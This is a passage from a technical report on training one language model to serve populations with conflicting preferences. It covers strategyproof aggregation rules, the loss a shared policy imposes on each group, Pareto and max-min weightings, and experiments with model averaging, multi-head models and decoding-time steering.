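Under the weighted mean, a group gains by exaggerating its scores. Group 2 can move the choice from A to C by multiplying its scores by 5, and to B by multiplying them by 7. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 prevents this but not other kinds of exaggeration. If group 2 is 35% of the population, then with honest scores A has a mean of 0.65 and C has a mean of 0.60, so A wins. If group 2 reports C as 1 instead of 0.6, C's mean rises to 0.74 and C, the group's compromise, wins.

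Max-min rewards the opposite behaviour, since a group gains by appearing badly off. If group 1 halves all its scores, the rule produces A 37.5% of the time instead of never. Group 1's true utility rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and group 2's falls from 0.6 to 0.375.

Separate objectives may make it more tempting to exaggerate ratings. One rater among thousands has little influence on a pooled score, but a representative who supplies all of a community's ratings can change that community's score at will. A representative could exaggerate with good intentions, believing that other groups do too.

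A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they truly prefer by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a rule is always equivalent to giving each person a menu of possible model behaviours and deploying that person's favourite. The menu may depend on other people's reports, but the person's own report cannot enlarge it.

They identify two practical kinds of strategyproof rule, assuming linear utilities. In *voting by issues*, people vote separately on each choice the model will face. Only the direction of a vote counts, so exaggerating has no effect. In a *random dictatorship*, the system draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's stated preferences matter only if that person is drawn.

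In the 80/20 example, a random dictatorship produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so group 1 gets 0.8 and group 2 gets 0.2. An even mixture of A and C would keep group 1 at 0.8 and raise group 2 to 0.3. The random dictatorship gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, but it never finds this compromise. Voting by issues would choose A over each alternative and leave group 2 with nothing.

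Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a single model can reproduce a random dictatorship's average effects. Pooled RLHF does so in the special case where raters always choose the option they prefer and each rater's share of the labels is the same on every question. The model then chooses each option as often as the raters did, without amplifying the majority. It loses this property if the developer weakens the KL penalty to concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs.

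Strategyproofness matters most when the people who supply judgments know that they are shaping a system that will affect them. Paid raters working through unrelated prompts have little to gain from misreporting their views. Carelessness is probably a larger problem with them, and a developer may reasonably prefer a rule that finds compromises to one that deters lying. An organised group negotiating over a public benefits system has the motive and the means to misreport, so a strategyproof rule may be worth using there even if it misses some compromises.

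## When one model can satisfy several objectives at once

When populations disagree, the rules for combining their objectives determine which populations must compromise. How much they must compromise depends on how far their scores differ and on whether the model has to treat every user the same way.

To find the theoretical limit, let π_u be the best policy for group u, given its score r_u and the usual KL penalty. Assume that every group has the same reference policy and penalty weight β, and that training finds the exact optimum.

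### When two groups share an optimal policy

Using the exact solution from earlier, the two best policies are equal when, for every output y that the reference policy can produce,

π_ref(y|x) · exp( r_1(x, y)/β ) / Z_1(x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r_2(x, y)/β ) / Z_2(x)

Cancelling π_ref and taking logarithms gives

r_1(x, y) − r_2(x, y) = β · log( Z_1(x)/Z_2(x) )

The right-hand side depends on the prompt but not on the output. Two groups therefore share an optimal policy only if their scores differ by the same amount for every output to a given prompt. If the scores do differ this way, the groups share an optimal policy, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes only Z. For example, a group that rates every picture one point lower than another group does not need its own objective.

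Groups that rank outputs the same way can still have different optimal policies. If one group picks A over B 90% of the time and another does so 70% of the time, both prefer A, but with β = 1 and an even reference policy, their optimal policies produce A 90% and 70% of the time. Few real populations would have exactly the same optimal policy, so it matters more how much worse a shared policy is for each group than its own.

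### The cost of a shared policy

Write F_u(π) for group u's penalised objective, its expected reward minus the KL penalty. The rearrangement used earlier to find the exact solution gives

F_u(π) = β · log Z_u(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_u )

The highest possible value is β log Z_u, which the group gets from its own best policy. Its loss under any other policy is therefore

loss_u(π) = β · KL( π ‖ π_u )

This is the exact size of the alignment gap that Chakraborty and colleagues tried to bound from below.

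Now weight each group's loss by w_u, with the weights adding up to 1. Let S(x) be the sum over all outputs of Π_u π_u(y|x)^(w_u), and let π_w be that product divided by S(x), so that its probabilities add up to 1. Then

Σ_u w_u · loss_u(π) = β · E[ log π(y|x) − Σ_u w_u log π_u(y|x) ] = β · KL( π ‖ π_w ) − β · log S(x)

Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π_w. The best single policy is therefore the normalised weighted geometric mean of the groups' best policies, and the weighted loss cannot go below

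−β · log Σ_y Π_u π_u(y|x)^(w_u)

This minimum is never negative because S(x) is at most 1. Each weighted geometric mean is at most the corresponding weighted arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic means add up to 1 over all outputs. If every weight is positive, S(x) equals 1 only when all the groups' policies are identical, which is the shared-optimum condition.

*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) derives the same identities and shows that π_w is also the policy a developer would get by training on the weighted average of the scores. This result requires each policy to be exactly optimal for its own score. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the shortfall stays small if each policy is close to its optimum.

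The geometric mean applies to complete answers, but language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In an example from Kurennoy and colleagues, two policies both use one opening 3/8 of the time and another 5/8 of the time. After the less common opening, both choose evenly between two endings. After the more common one, they favor different endings, each with 90% probability. With equal weights, the best single policy uses each opening half the time, shifting away from the opening after which the two policies disagree. Taking the geometric mean token by token would keep the 3/8 and 5/8 split and, at β = 1, raise the weighted loss from 0.288 to 0.319.

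Developers who have trained a policy for each group can also estimate S(x). They generate answers token by token from the product, multiply the normalising constants from each step, and average the results over many answers. This average can be very noisy for long answers.

### The best single policy in the 80/20 example

In the earlier two-output example, the best policies at β = 1 produce A 90% of the time for group 1 and 10% of the time for group 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the two products are

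A: 0.9^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 = 0.580

B: 0.1^0.8 × 0.9^0.2 = 0.155

They add up to 0.735, so the best single policy produces A with probability 0.580/0.735 = 0.789. Group 1's loss is 0.05 and group 2's is 1.32, which gives a weighted loss of −log 0.735 = 0.308.

Each group's loss is 0.51 under the untrained reference policy, which produces A and B equally often. Training on the best combined objective therefore makes the model much worse for group 2 than leaving it untrained.

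Pooled training gives A a probability of 0.74 because it averages the groups' choice probabilities. Averaging their rewards instead gives a reward gap of 1.32, and σ(1.32) is 0.789. The two results would match if the logistic curve were a straight line. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* points out that treating the two results as equal is an approximation.

The error is small here. The pooled policy has a loss of 0.10 for group 1 and 1.16 for group 2, for a weighted loss of 0.315. A developer would get the same policy by averaging the scores with weights of about 74% and 26%, so it happens to help the minority slightly.

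With three outputs the effect can be much larger. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes three equally common types of reader who score summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Averaging the rewards puts medium summaries last, but pooling puts them narrowly first. With an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the best single policy writes medium summaries 2% of the time, compared with 36% for the pooled policy. Pooling has the same effect here as giving type 3, whose members barely care about length, 51% of the weight instead of a third.

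The same paper found a similar reversal in Pew Research Center survey data from 5,101 people in the United States. Respondents rated how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). Pooling ranked C first, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. The average reward ranked D first.

A developer may still prefer the medium summary, since the average-reward policy gives types 1 and 2 the wrong length about half the time.

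### Compatible and conflicting objectives

Lowering β shows whether a single policy can satisfy both groups despite their disagreement, which the minimum loss at a single value of β does not show. The table gives the minimum weighted loss for three pairs of equal-sized groups, starting from an even reference policy.

| What the groups want | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer A, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.004 | less than 0.001 |
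| One wants positive reviews, the other short ones | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| One prefers A and the other B, each with probability 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.03 |

In the review example, reviews are positive or negative and short or long, and all four combinations are equally common. One group cares only that a review is positive and the other only that it is short, and each group's reward is 2.20 higher when it gets what it wants. At β = 1, the best single policy is positive 75% of the time and short 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, nearly every review is both positive and short. The remaining loss comes from the penalty, because a policy that satisfies both groups must move further from the reference policy than one that satisfies either group alone.

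As β approaches zero, the minimum weighted loss approaches

Σ_u w_u · max_y r_u(x, y) − max_y Σ_u w_u · r_u(x, y)

With positive weights, this is zero exactly when some output is a top choice for every group. The objectives are then *compatible* on that prompt, even if the groups' scores differ greatly. If no such output exists, they *conflict*, and a weaker penalty generally increases the loss from the conflict. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect for a model trained on one weighting of several criteria. With a small KL penalty, the model concentrates on the outputs that score best under that weighting and does worse under a weighting that favours a different output.

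In Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment, each group was nearly indifferent to the quality the other cared about, so their objectives were compatible. Pooled training still failed the minority. A bad result for one group is therefore not evidence of a conflict until the developer has looked for outputs that both groups rate highly.

### One model can contain several policies

The minimum loss above applies to a policy that gives every user the same distribution of outputs. But if the model's input includes the user's group, the same network can produce A 90% of the time for group 1 and 10% of the time for group 2. This conditional policy, written π(y|x, u), brings both losses to zero when it equals π_u for each group.

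Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of the responses gives an average utility of ½, but a policy that chooses the response based on each user's type gives everyone a utility of 1.

Knowing the group also removes the need to choose a rule for combining objectives, at least in the ideal case. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adds a description of the group to the prompt. Each group's objective then depends only on the outputs for prompts that describe that group, so improving those outputs doesn't make any other group worse off. A policy that is best for every group therefore maximises both the weighted mean and the minimum of the groups' objectives.

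In practice, the groups still share the network's parameters, so training on a large group's data can change how the model responds to a small one. The same paper reports that giving more weight to groups with high losses improved results for the worst-performing groups, which would not happen if ordinary training had already reached every group's optimum.

Conditioning doesn't help with every difference in preferences. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) compares a policy that makes one choice for everyone with a policy that chooses separately for each user. If user u prefers the first of two options with probability z_u, their success rates are

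one choice for everyone: max( E[z_u], 1 − E[z_u] )

separate choices: E[ max( z_u, 1 − z_u ) ]

If we treat each group in the 80/20 example as a set of identical users, the success rate rises from 74% to 90%. For the two groups that prefer A with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9, it stays at 80%. The gain typically increases with disagreement, according to the paper, but only disagreement about which option is better has this effect.

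### When the model is unsure whom it serves

A conditional policy works only if the information about the user is accurate. Suppose that in the 80/20 example, the group label is correct for 90% of each group's members. Because group 1 is four times as large, only 69% of the people labelled as group 2 belong to it. The best policy therefore gives everyone with that label B 70% of the time instead of 90%.

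| At β = 1 | Group 1's loss | Group 2's loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 0.05 | 1.32 | 0.308 |
| Label that is 90% accurate | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.145 |
| Perfect label | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The imperfect label roughly halves the weighted loss, but it doubles group 1's loss because the model treats one in ten members of group 1 as if they belonged to group 2. If the label carried no information, the conditional policy could do no better than a single policy.

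A model can also learn about a user from that user's choices. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) identifies a condition on user diversity that is necessary and sufficient for the total loss to stay bounded over time. In its simulations, loss built up only at the start, while the model was identifying the user. This result is more encouraging for an assistant with a regular user than for a system that answers a single question from a stranger.

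People can belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations of memberships, and training a separate policy for each combination would divide the data into very small parts. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one policy to do well on average for every named group. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, they measured each group's distortion against the best fixed mixture for that group. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their policy, compared with 1.28 with Nash learning, which served everyone the same mixture.

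Conditioning on a group does not resolve disagreements among its members. Brodkey and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for groups whose members nearly share a favourite response.

### Conflicts that remain

Some conflicts remain however well the model knows its users:

| Situation | Example | What one model can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible objectives | Positive and short film reviews | Almost no loss with a single policy and a weak penalty |
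| Conflict, with a known group and separate outputs | How much chilli to put in one's own dinner | No loss in principle with a conditional policy |
| Conflict, with an unknown group | An anonymous user's first question | A loss that shrinks as the model learns about the user |
| Conflict over a shared output | A rule that decides which applicants keep their benefits | At least the minimum loss of a single policy |

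In the last case, identifying users more accurately does not reduce the loss, because everyone must share the same output. A picture on a public poster is similar, since people from every population will see it no matter who requested it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adds that a single policy may also be preferable when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

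### The Pareto frontier

When the groups must share a policy, some compromises are still better than others. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of policies that developers cannot improve for one group without making another worse off. In the 80/20 example at β = 1, developers can trace it by changing the weights:

| Weight on group 1 | Share of A | Group 1's loss | Group 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
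| 1.0 | 90% | 0 | 1.76 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 0.05 | 1.32 |
| 0.6 | 61% | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 10% | 1.76 | 0 |

Always producing A is not on the frontier, because both groups would prefer the policy that produces A 90% of the time. Always producing A gives group 1 a loss of 0.11 and group 2 a loss of 2.30. Everyone can support moving from a policy off the frontier to one that is better for every group. But moving along the frontier helps one group and hurts the other, so choosing between policies on it requires a moral argument.

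In the idealised case, every policy on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of the groups' objectives, with non-negative weights. This is because, when a developer mixes two policies, each group's penalised objective is at least as high as the same mixture of its values under the two policies. The set of values that the groups can reach, together with everything below it, is therefore convex, so each point on its upper boundary maximises some such weighted sum. *Panacea* (2024) uses this kind of argument to show that, under its assumptions, weighted sums recover the whole frontier for RLHF.

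### The weights behind the max-min policy

The same reasoning explains why the penalised max-min policy is optimal for some weighted sum of the groups' scores. Write its weights as λ_u, to distinguish them from the group shares w_u. For any fixed policy, the lowest group value equals the smallest weighted average over all possible weights, which puts all the weight on the worst-off group. Because the objectives are concave in the policy and linear in the weights, a minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to change places:

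max_π min_u F_u(π) = min_λ max_π Σ_u λ_u · F_u(π) = min_λ β · log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( Σ_u λ_u r_u(x, y)/β )

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses the same kind of theorem, published by Ky Fan in 1953, for a policy that must perform well under uncertain rewards. The developer finds the weights that minimise the last expression. Because the KL penalty gives each set of weights a single best policy, the best policy for the minimising weights is the max-min policy.

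In the 80/20 example, suppose each group's scores for A and B average zero. The expression then equals 0.51 if all the weight is on either group and 0 if the weights are equal. The max-min weights are therefore ½ and ½, despite the groups' unequal sizes. The resulting policy produces A half the time, as the reference policy already did, so the rule protects group 2 by leaving the model unchanged on this prompt.

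*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) claims that all the weight in the max-min problem falls on a single group. This example contradicts that claim. The claim holds if one group remains the worst off even under its own best policy. Otherwise, the solution has to balance at least two groups.

These weights, like the max-min rule itself, depend on each score's arbitrary zero point. For example, if group 2's scores were 0.5 higher, the policy would produce A 61% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under mild conditions, the only combinations of scores unaffected by such arbitrary choices are weighted sums with fixed weights, plus a constant.

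Developers usually have to search for the weights during training. The method in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows with its current loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then updates the policy. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min training as the limiting case of a family of combination rules, and handles these rules by solving a series of problems that each use only a weighted sum.

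These results assume that the developer can choose any probability distribution over outputs. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can miss parts of the frontier when policies cannot randomise. Suppose option A is worth 1 to group 1 and nothing to group 2, B is the reverse, and C is worth 0.4 to each. Without a penalty, either A or B has a weighted sum of at least 0.5 whatever the weights, so C is never selected. An even mixture of A and B would be better for both groups than C, since it gives each an average of 0.5. But an authority that has to publish one fixed rule can't use a mixture, and C is then the only option that gives both groups anything.

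The problem need not be concave in a network's parameters, even when it is concave in the output probabilities. Similarly, *SURF* (2026) notes that for models that make a sequence of decisions, the penalised problem is generally not convex in the policy, and becomes convex only when restated in terms of how often each situation and action occurs. Training with the right weights may therefore still stop at a policy short of the frontier.

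## Training one model to serve several populations

In theory, a conditional policy can serve each population as well as a separate model would, provided that its input identifies the population and each population can get its own output. A developer building one has to decide what user information the model receives, which parameters the populations share, and how much training to repeat when a new population is added.

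Most of the evidence on these choices comes from experiments that use stand-ins for populations, typically two or three public reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The experiments test how well one language model can trade off these qualities. This is easier than serving two populations that want opposite answers to the same question, because many answers score well on all of the qualities.

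### Telling the model whom it serves

The easiest method is to describe the user in the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct different descriptions of the same 152 people, without further training. A second AI model rated how strongly each answer expressed the values relevant to the question, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between those ratings and each person's value scores.

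| Information in the prompt | Rank correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| None | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 |
| The two values most relevant to the question and the person | 0.372 |

The demographic description was almost useless. Even with two values named, human readers rated those values only 0.19 points higher, on a six-point scale, than in answers written without any description.

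Training can teach a model to follow such descriptions more closely. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used three pairs of opposite preferences: answers for a child or for a PhD student, concise or detailed answers, and friendly or unfriendly ones. Choosing one from each pair gives eight combinations. Their conditional training has four steps:

1. Add one combination of three preferences to the prompt.
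2. Let the model answer.
3. Score the answer on each of the three preferences separately, and average the scores.
4. Update the model to raise that average, and repeat with the other combinations.

GPT-4 supplied all the preference labels, so these objectives were simulated.

### Averaging the parameters of separate models

A developer can instead train a model for each objective and blend the finished models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, described the procedure:

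1. Start with identical copies of one pre-trained model.
2. Fine-tune each copy on its own score, which gives parameters θ₁, …, θ_N.
3. For a user who gives the scores weights λ₁, …, λ_N, run one network with parameters Σ_i λ_i θ_i.

Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense. It works here because fine-tuning moves each copy only a short way from their common starting point. Over short distances, a network's outputs change almost linearly with its parameters, so

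z( Σ_i λ_i θ_i ) ≈ Σ_i λ_i z(θ_i)

where z stands for the logits, the numbers that a network assigns to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Averaging logits is equivalent to taking a weighted geometric mean of the token probabilities. The blended model therefore approximates the best single policy, one token at a time. In the 80/20 example, blending the two groups' models by group share would bring the output close to that policy's 79% for A.

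In an image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues got better results by averaging the networks' predictions than by using the approximation, but averaging predictions requires running every network for each answer.

For text, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7b with two reward models per task, and with four in one test. In news summarisation, one reward model measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. They compared the blends with a series of models trained directly on weighted sums of the two scores. The measure was the area between each set of models and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The blends scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 0.340 and 1.186 for the directly trained models. The blends therefore did about as well with only two training runs as the directly trained models did with one run per weighting.

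The blends also scored above the straight line between the two specialised models, so an equal-weight blend scored, on balance, at least as high as their midpoint. A population served alone loses nothing, because setting its weight to 1 gives its own specialised model.

Rame and colleagues also tested an image generator on two models of aesthetic taste, which come closer to the tastes of different populations. One taste model was trained on the AVA dataset and the other on a mix of real-life and manga images. A blend of 80–90% of the generator trained for the AVA model and 10–20% of the one trained for the other beat the pure AVA generator on both scores. Because training is imperfect, a model trained for one standard is not always the best available by that standard.

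Jang and colleagues compared parameter averaging with conditional training. They trained six models, one for each preference, and averaged the parameters of the three that matched a simulated user's combination. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five methods.

| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no preferences given | 44.0% | 42.4% |
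| Ordinary RLHF on one general score | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Imitation of the answers GPT-4 preferred | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Conditional training | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Separate models, averaged | 55.2% | 55.3% |

In direct comparisons, averaging beat conditional training 53% of the time according to GPT-4, but only 44% according to the 24 human judges. The human judgments deserve more weight because GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels. Neither result is firm, because the test used only 50 prompts and the researchers had used the same prompts to decide which version of each model to keep.

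Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which answers were more helpful in general. Ordinary RLHF came first, while the methods that adapt to preferences, conditional training and averaging, did about as well as the starting model.

### Sharing most of the network

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained one network with several output layers, called heads. The shared part of the network processes the text, and each head turns the result into next-token probabilities for one objective. All heads start as near-copies of the original output layer. Each training comparison updates the shared part and the head for its objective. A user can choose one head or a weighted average of the heads' logits.

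For text, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on comparisons labelled for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and scored the outputs with reward models:

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| DPO on all comparisons pooled | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 |
| Separate models, averaged | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 |
| MODPO, a version of DPO with fixed weights | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
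| Helpfulness head | 0.631 | 0.347 | 0.224 |
| Honesty head | 0.626 | 0.352 | 0.230 |
| Truthfulness head | 0.626 | 0.346 | 0.229 |
| All three heads, averaged | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

The averaged heads beat each individual head, even on the score that head was trained on. This suggests that the three scores mostly reward the same answers, so the experiment is a weak test of whether one model can serve different objectives. The table includes no model trained on one objective alone, so the results don't show how much sharing a model lowers each score.

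A second experiment used comparisons in which the helpfulness and honesty labels disagree. Pooled DPO fell to 0.340 on helpfulness and 0.073 on honesty, far below the untrained model. The helpfulness head reached 0.620 on helpfulness, and the honesty head reached 0.360 on honesty. Separate objectives did better here, but averaging opposed labels cannot by itself explain why pooled DPO fell so far. If the pool holds both labels for a pair, the best fit is an implied reward gap of zero, which leaves the ratio of the two answers' probabilities unchanged. DPO controls only this ratio, so both probabilities can drift, which likely contributed to the drop.

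Shen and colleagues also trained five heads at once, adding accuracy and engagement in mathematics to the three value scores. Accuracy was 0.725, the same as with two heads, and engagement fell from 0.873 to 0.859. The value scores were only 0.006, 0.006 and 0.020 higher than the starting model's.

### Aiming at a compromise that is not a weighted sum

Parameter averaging and multiple heads need weights from the developer or the user. A rule such as max-min states the desired result and leaves the weights to be found. *Projection Optimization* gives a procedure for a family of such rules. Let z_i be the policy's expected reward on score i, minus the KL penalty. The developer defines a target set of acceptable results:

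( Σ_i α_i z_i^p )^(1/p) ≥ c, with p ≤ 1

The α_i are importance weights that add up to 1, and c is the required level. With p = 1 the left side is the weighted mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean, which is Nash welfare, and as p approaches minus infinity it becomes the lowest score. The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Average the results of all policies found so far.
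2. Find the nearest point in the target set, and the direction from the average to that point.
3. Use that direction as the weights in an ordinary weighted sum, and find the best policy for it.

In the earlier three-output example, output A gives the two groups utilities of 1 and 0, B gives 0 and 1, and C gives 0.6 to each. Suppose the target is at least 0.6 for both groups, there is no KL penalty, and the first policy produces A. The nearest target point to (1, 0) is (1, 0.6), so all the weight goes to group 2 and the next policy produces B. The average utilities across the two policies are then (0.5, 0.5). The nearest target point is now (0.6, 0.6), so the groups get equal weight and the next policy produces C. Each later round selects C again, and the average for each group rises from 0.53 after three rounds to 0.58 after ten.

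Step 3 needs no new training if the developer already has a model for each score, because Shi and colleagues' method can combine the models' logits. The experiments used seven rounds and three versions of Llama 2 7B, trained on public reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The table shows the distance from the target set at p = 0.5 (lower is better), averaged over five choices of importance weights.

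| Scores combined | Projection | Averaged parameters | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Harmlessness and humour | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

This comparison favours projection, which minimises the distance being measured, while the other two methods treat the importance weights as weights in a sum. Those two methods might come closer with better-chosen weights. The procedure's main benefit is that it finds those weights automatically.

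The framework also covers several groups, each with its own importance weights, p and required level. The developer can aim for the region that satisfies every group, or minimise a combined measure of how far each group is from its target. Importance weights can come from feedback. People say which score differs most between two answers, and frequently named scores get more weight.

However, all groups share the same underlying scores. Two populations may weigh harmlessness differently, but the method assumes they agree on which answers are harmful. Populations that disagree about this need separate harmlessness scores.

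### Steering a frozen model

A developer can also leave the main model untouched and steer it while it writes. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, trained a small reward model that scores each possible next token. The user supplies a vector of weights, α, and the probability of each token becomes proportional to

π_base(token) · π_reward(token | α)^(1/β)

This is the exact solution from the start of the report, applied one token at a time.

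During training, the developer repeatedly draws random weights α for the objectives and fits the reward model to comparisons for each objective, weighted by α. An additional loss term uses labels based on the weighted sum of the objectives' scores. All objectives share the reward model's features. The model uses α to combine the objectives' text descriptions into one vector, which determines how much to scale and shift each feature.

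The researchers measured the whole range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of score combinations that a method's results match or beat. A larger hypervolume is better.

| Method | What the developer trains | Steering or adapting a 7B model | Steering a 65B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged parameters | Two language models | 68.5 | – |
| Averaged logits | Two language models | 88.7 | – |
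| GenARM | Two reward models | 97.7 | 111.7 |
| PARM | One reward model, with a separate part per objective | 109.0 | 120.9 |
| UniARM | One fully shared reward model | 129.2 | 131.8 |

With humour as a third objective, UniARM's lead over PARM was smaller, with a hypervolume of 125.6 to PARM's 119.2. Full sharing therefore helped in these tests. But hypervolume combines all the trade-offs into one number, so it does not show whether the shared model matches a dedicated one at either extreme. The reward models that scored the results had also labelled the training data, so the experiment shows that the system follows those reward models, which may not reflect what people want.

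Shen and colleagues steered in larger steps, generating several candidates for the next step of an answer, scoring each with a reward model for the chosen objective, and keeping the best. In mathematics, this raised accuracy from 0.685 to as much as 0.799, more than any of their training methods achieved, but took about four times as long as ordinary sampling.

### Adding a module for each value

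Specialised parts can also be small additions to one main model. Poole and Jahanbakhsh kept the main model's parameters fixed and trained 19 adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, one for each value in their questionnaire. They trained each adapter on pairs of AI-written answers in which one answer expressed the value strongly. For each question, the system attaches the adapters for the two values that it would name in the prompt.

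The adapters alone reached a correlation of 0.377 with people's values, about the same as naming the two values in the prompt. Combining the two methods raised the correlation to 0.522, the best result in the study. An AI judge's score for reasoning quality fell from 4.00 out of 5 for the unadapted model to 3.41, while human judges' scores fell less, from 4.10 to 3.88.

This study used real people's value profiles, so it is more informative about users than the tests with public reward models. But the adapters learned each value from a language model's output, and nobody from the populations rated the training answers. Ali and colleagues trained on ratings from real demographic groups, but they built a separate model for each group.

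### New weights and new populations

A new weighting of familiar objectives causes few problems. Rame and colleagues found that setting the parameter weights equal to the user's weights was close to optimal in image captioning. Shen and colleagues could shift gradually between accuracy and engagement by changing the weights on the heads. UniARM is trained on random weightings, so a new one is usually close to some used in training.

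Averaging can also work for new combinations of preferences. No model in Jang and colleagues' experiment had trained on three preferences together. The researchers then added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which doubled the number of combinations to 16. Averaging needed only two new models, while conditional training started again with all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the averaged models in 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. Human raters did not judge this test, and they had disagreed with GPT-4 on the earlier one.

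Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system could serve people whose profiles it had not seen in training. All 152 profiles were new to it, but they were mixtures of the same 19 values.

To serve a population with a new standard, however, a developer needs some of that population's own judgments. Suppose a developer has trained one model on the family-first population's judgments and another on the career-first population's. A third population thinks the woman with the job offer should ask her brother to share the care of their parents. If both models rarely give that answer, no average of them will give it often. Rame and colleagues' guarantee likewise assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of the rewards used in training. A conditional model has the same limit, because for a population name not used in training, it can draw only on associations from pre-training, which may be stereotypes.

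### When objectives interfere

Interference during training comes from shared parameters. Suppose that g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two populations' losses, L₁ and L₂. A small training step of size ε for population 1 changes the parameters θ by −εg₁. Its effect on population 2 is

L₂(θ − εg₁) ≈ L₂(θ) − ε · (g₁ · g₂)

A training step for population 1 also lowers population 2's loss if the dot product of their loss gradients, g₁ · g₂, is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. Separate heads reduce the number of shared parameters, but the gradients can still conflict in those that remain shared.

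Accuracy and engagement conflicted mildly in Shen and colleagues' tutoring experiment. Pooled DPO reached an accuracy of 0.704, while the averaged heads reached 0.689 with slightly higher engagement. The conflict was larger with steering. Selecting each reply for accuracy raised accuracy from 0.640 to 0.713 but lowered engagement from 0.338 to 0.266.

Averaging separately trained models avoids conflicts during training but can cancel what the models learned. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a model that locates objects in pictures, one each for small, medium and large objects. Training on small objects made the model worse at large ones. An equal average of the three versions only matched the starting model's performance. Training one model on the scores for all three sizes had much the same result.

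Modules can interfere with each other as well. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tried adding a vector for each value to the model's internal activations. When they added more than two vectors at once, each had less effect and the text was more likely to become incoherent.

A shared model can also serve populations unequally because of the starting model's own tendencies, even when the developer treats their objectives the same way. With adapters and prompting combined, the correlation with users' values ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, depending on which value the user ranked highest. It was generally lowest for people who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the model's earlier training toward caution and concern for others makes those values harder for it to express.

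### What developers of deployed assistants say they do

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe a shared set of default behaviours that can be adjusted. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Some rules apply whatever anyone asks. Within those rules, businesses that build on the model can change its behaviour, and users can change it further where the business allows. The defaults apply where neither has changed them. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude has a similar structure, with a short list of absolute limits.

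This resembles the common minimum discussed earlier, with variation above it that comes mainly from instructions at the time of use, a form of conditioning by prompt. Neither document sets out a separate training objective for each population, but a specification describes intended behaviour and need not list every training step.

### The cost of serving ten populations

Suppose a developer wants to serve ten populations with one 7-billion-parameter model and needs 10,000 labelled comparisons from each. At one minute per comparison, people would take about 1,700 hours to label them all. The developer could instead collect about 300 ratings per population, the point at which the community scorers levelled off, and use a scorer for each population to label the rest. This reduces the human work to about 3,000 ratings, but the trained model inherits the scorers' mistakes.

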